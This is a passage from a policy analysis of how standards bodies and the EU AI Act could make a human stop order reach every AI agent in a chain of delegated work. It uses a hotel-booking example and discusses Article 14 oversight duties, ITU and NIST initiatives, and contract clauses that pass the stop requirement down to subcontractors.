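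A finished specification can take a faster route. JTC 1 lets approved outside organisations submit one, and the member countries vote on it without redrafting it. A Linux Foundation affiliate used this route for SPDX, a format for listing the components of a software product, which became ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021. The Linux Foundation also houses MCP and A2A, so a stop report that had worked in those projects could probably take the same route.

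### The ITU's agent standard, approved early

ITU-T, the standards arm of the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), publishes standards called Recommendations. In September 2025, two Chinese institutes proposed a Recommendation on agent interoperability. One of the institutes was CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry. ITU's *Technical Requirements for AI Agent Interoperability* (2025) lists Ant Group, Huawei, Alibaba and ZTE as supporters of the work item, F.AAI, and gives December 2027 as its target date.

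The ITU approved the text as Recommendation F.748.93 on 29 August 2026, according to ISO's August list, which also covers ITU work. That was sixteen months ahead of the target and a little over nine months after the ITU registered the item. A drafter who had planned to comment in 2027 would now have to propose a revision or a new item.

The ITU can move this fast because many technical texts follow a short approval procedure. Once a study group consents to a draft, members have four weeks to comment, and the text passes if nobody raises a substantive objection. An earlier Recommendation on testing individual agents took 51 days from consent to approval, according to the dates in ITU's *Requirements and evaluation methods of artificial intelligence agents* (2025). But ITU-T completed 101 items in August 2026, so it seems unlikely that many members examined each one closely.

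ITU's *AI Agents* says F.AAI lets agents discover tasks and communicate through "unified task and message objects". A2A already has tasks and messages, so a hotel company might have to support two versions of each. Neither this description nor the work item's own summary mentions stop orders or human approval. *AI Agents* also lists a separate work item on collaboration among several agents, including a control system for them. That item may be the best place at the ITU to propose that a stop order should cover the whole group.

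Study Group 17, the part of the ITU that handles security, is also working on identity. It created a new line of work on AI in April 2026 and a focus group on trust and identity for people and agents, as it told the IETF in ITU's *Update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026). Study Group 17's chair, Arnaud Taddei, also spoke at the agentproto session in Vienna. The focus group is open to any expert, and ITU planned its first two meetings for Paris in November 2026 and Geneva in January 2027.

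Le Poidevin, reporting for Reuters, describes the group's aim as keeping agents identifiable and under "meaningful human control", particularly in areas such as payments. But the group's terms of reference, published by the ITU, exclude agent protocols and AI governance, so it could define a stop contact as part of an agent's identity, but probably not the order sent to that contact. A study group would also have to adopt its output before it became a Recommendation. As The Next Web (2026) notes, the ITU doesn't enforce its standards, and companies may have settled on their own by the time the group reports.

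### Fail-safe design at IEEE and AI security at ETSI

IEEE, an engineers' association best known for the Wi-Fi standards, began work in 2017 on a standard for fail-safe design in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems and published it in 2024 as IEEE 7009. A drafter could cite it for the safe states that a controlled stop needs.

IEEE 7001, a transparency standard from 2021, sets separate levels of explanation for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts, so a product can score well for one audience and badly for another. The same approach would suit the trip, where the traveller needs a one-line notice that the hotel has charged €590 and an investigator needs the whole delegation chain. The standard would need a new category for overseers such as the travel manager.

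ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has published EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. One of its principles, enabling human responsibility for AI, could include the requirement that nobody can forge, block or switch off a stop order. "EN" means it is a European Standard, but that alone doesn't make it a harmonised one.

ETSI's report GR ENI 056, published in October 2025, explores how several agents could work together inside the core of a mobile network, according to ITU. The report is a study and sets no requirements. It also covers an easier case than a booking that involves five companies, because one network operator can control every agent in its core.

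### Article 14 and the duty to allow a stop

In the EU, human oversight is a legal duty for some AI systems. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
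- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider builds them in or tells the deployer (the organisation using the system) what to put in place. A separate article requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A provider that breaks the high-risk rules faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

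The trip to Vienna probably isn't covered, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and access to education, but not hotel bookings. Now suppose the traveller is a job applicant, and an employer's screening agent ranks the applicants and asks the travel agent to book trips for the best five. Nannini and colleagues class recruitment agents as high-risk, so a manager must be able to stop the screening agent. If the manager stops it because the ranking was biased, Article 14 does not clearly require the travel, flight and hotel agents to stop as well.

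The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC to turn the Act's requirements into standards. Their joint committee, JTC 21, is drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight under Articles 12 to 14. The draft is confidential, so outsiders can only infer from the law what it might require. For the stop duty, the standard could include requirements like these.

| Wording of Article 14 | Possible requirement | How to test it on the screening agent |
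|---|---|---|
| Notice malfunctions | Show the time of each agent's last confirmed status | Disconnect one agent and see whether the screen changes to *unknown* |
| Reverse the output | List the effects of each decision and say which can be reversed | Reverse one rejection and check that the applicant returns to the list |
| Interrupt the system | Confirm a stop only when no further effect can occur | Stop the agent while a rejection email is waiting to go out |
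| Halt in a safe state | State in advance what the agent may finish after a stop | Check that it saves the rankings but contacts no applicants |

Nannini and colleagues expect other drafts in the series to also matter for agents. The risk management standard has to account for a system's autonomy, and the cybersecurity standard raises the question of where in the design to enforce an agent's permissions. A drafter who wants gates outside the model would have to argue for them in the cybersecurity group rather than the oversight group.

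### Whether the Act can see a group of agents

Legal scholars cited by Nannini and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a separate technical product with a fixed level of risk and fixed roles for the companies involved. Agents that pass work to one another fit these assumptions poorly. In the trip example, the hotel company is a supplier when it takes the booking and a customer when it hands the room search to a fourth company. The Future Society, a policy organisation, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

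The Act's defenders can reply that its definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover a group. Nannini and colleagues think the Act deliberately leaves "agent" undefined because it regulates what systems do, whatever their design. If one company supplied the screening agent and all the booking agents, it could treat them as one high-risk system with one stop button. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with most suppliers whose AI systems, tools or services it builds into that system, and the agreement could include a duty to pass on stop orders.

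This reply works best when the provider chose the other agents in advance. It is weaker when the travel agent finds a hotel agent during the task, or when the hotel agent delegates again without telling anyone. The critics are also right that guidance is missing, since by early 2026 the Commission's AI Office had published nothing specifically on agents. A useful amendment to prEN 18229-1 would require the overseer's stop command to reach any work the system has delegated, or else require the system to report which parts it can't confirm have stopped.

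There is still some time to propose it, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

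CEN and CENELEC aim to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2026. If they do, companies will have about a year before the first date, and the Commission must still assess and cite each standard. To save time, CEN and CENELEC can publish six of the most delayed drafts after a successful public enquiry, without a further vote. The enquiry is therefore likely to be the last good chance to comment on those drafts through a national standards body. Later proposals would have to wait for a revision.

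### NIST's initiative and a profile it hasn't announced

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three pillars: helping industry develop agent standards and helping the US lead in international standards bodies; supporting open-source agent protocols; and funding or doing research on agent security and identity. The initiative opened with a request for information on agent security, which closed on 9 March, and the paper on agent identity. NIST has since published a summary of comments on the paper. NIST also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on barriers to using agents in particular sectors.

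Meta Intelligence claims that NIST will publish an "AI Agent Interoperability Profile" in the last quarter of 2026, with A2A and MCP as its baselines. NIST's announcement doesn't mention the profile or either protocol. Meta Intelligence also lists the pillars as interoperability, security, and testing and evaluation, which doesn't match NIST's own list. It would be premature for a drafter to plan around the profile unless NIST announces it.

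An older NIST project may be more useful. In August 2025, NIST proposed sets of security controls for AI, called overlays, including one for multi-agent systems. The overlays adapt SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls that US federal agencies already have to use, so a requirement to stop delegated work could reach those agencies sooner through an overlay than through a new standard.

### How contracts make guidance binding

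The W3C's accessibility guidelines show how voluntary guidelines can become compulsory. In 2017 a US agency wrote them into the rules for technology that federal agencies buy or build, so companies had to meet them to win those contracts. In Europe, the three recognised standards bodies put them into a standard, EN 301 549, which the Commission cited under the law on public-sector websites. By then the guidelines had been in use for years, and developers had tools to check whether their work met them. A stop report would need a similar history of use and similar tools before it could follow the same route.

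Contracts can also carry a requirement down a chain of suppliers. The US Department of Defense requires contractors that hold certain sensitive information to follow a NIST security publication, SP 800-171, and to put the same duty in their subcontracts. An employer could do the same for the trip. Its contract with the travel company might say:

*The supplier shall return a stop report within 60 seconds of a valid stop order, shall repay any charge started after it received the order, and shall require the same of every company to which it delegates work.*

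If the hotel company charges €590 after the order, the employer recovers the money from the travel company, which recovers it from the hotel company. Without the last part of the clause, the travel company would have to pay the €590 itself or argue about who was at fault. The clause should also name the version of the standard and the conformance level, because "complies with NIST guidance" is too vague for a court to apply.

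This depends on bargaining power. A government or a large employer can insist on such a clause, but a firm that books ten trips a year has to accept the travel company's standard terms. Public buyers in the EU must accept products that meet a cited standard's requirements in another way, so they can't use a contract to force suppliers onto one protocol. They can avoid this problem with a clause that describes what a stop must achieve, since suppliers could meet it using any protocol.

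### American and Chinese influence

NIST describes its initiative as "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". The ITU's interoperability standard came from Chinese institutes with the backing of Chinese companies, and CAICT also edits a new ITU item on agent benchmarks, according to ITU's *Executive summary* (2026). China's national AI committee, also called SC42, lists intelligent agents among its priorities, according to SESEC (2025). If each country builds on its own standards, a Chinese hotel agent and an American travel agent might need a translator between them, which could change the meaning of a stop order, for example by turning "stop all work under this task" into "close this task".

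The split isn't complete. SC 42 has an American chair but nominated a Chinese editor for a project in 2024, and both countries attended JTC 1's May plenary. Huawei and Alibaba helped present agentproto at the IETF. At the ITU, a Ukrainian company, Management Company Elixir, proposed a reply to a query about F.748.93. A drafter can reduce the risk by offering the same short list of meanings to SC 42 and the ITU. Both sides benefit if a hotel booking stops when the customer cancels it, even if they compete over the protocol that carries it.

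### Closed drafts, fees and the case for formal bodies

Anyone can read an IETF draft on the day its author posts it, but Elixir's paper is available only to people with an ITU member account, and JTC 21's working drafts are confidential. The ITU and ETSI publish their finished standards free of charge, and IEEE offers several of its AI ethics standards free, including the one on transparency. ISO, IEC and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC usually charge. Their fees are a bigger obstacle for a student or small charity that wants to check whether a product conforms than for a hotel company. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest in seeing them can override copyright, which should make it easier to get access to any standard cited under the AI Act.

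Participation is uneven as well. Of the 25 voting members listed for JTC 1's May plenary, two were African (Nigeria and South Africa) and one was Latin American (Brazil). Consumers, workers and small companies have organisations that represent them in European standards work with funding under EU law, but safety researchers don't. These organisations can't vote on the result.

Formal bodies nonetheless have some advantages over the open-source projects. Governments can cite formal standards without appearing to favour one company's product. Trade law also gives governments some reason to use these standards, because World Trade Organization members must base technical rules for goods on relevant international standards where these exist and are suitable, though this requirement may not cover an agent sold as an online service. Countries can also take part through national delegations even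 if none of their companies help maintain MCP or A2A.

The best evidence in favour of formal standards bodies is the emergency stop on machines. IEC and ISO committees agreed on what each category of stop must achieve, and manufacturers have applied those definitions to very different equipment for decades. Slow procedure did little harm because the definitions didn't depend on any particular wiring. The same should hold for agents if the formal standard defines only what must be true when a company reports *stopped*, and leaves the message format to projects that can change it every six months. A drafter in Europe should start with the public enquiry on prEN 18229-1, because it has the nearest deadline and the strongest legal effect. Elsewhere, it makes more sense to get the stop report working between two companies first, then submit it to JTC 1 as a finished specification.
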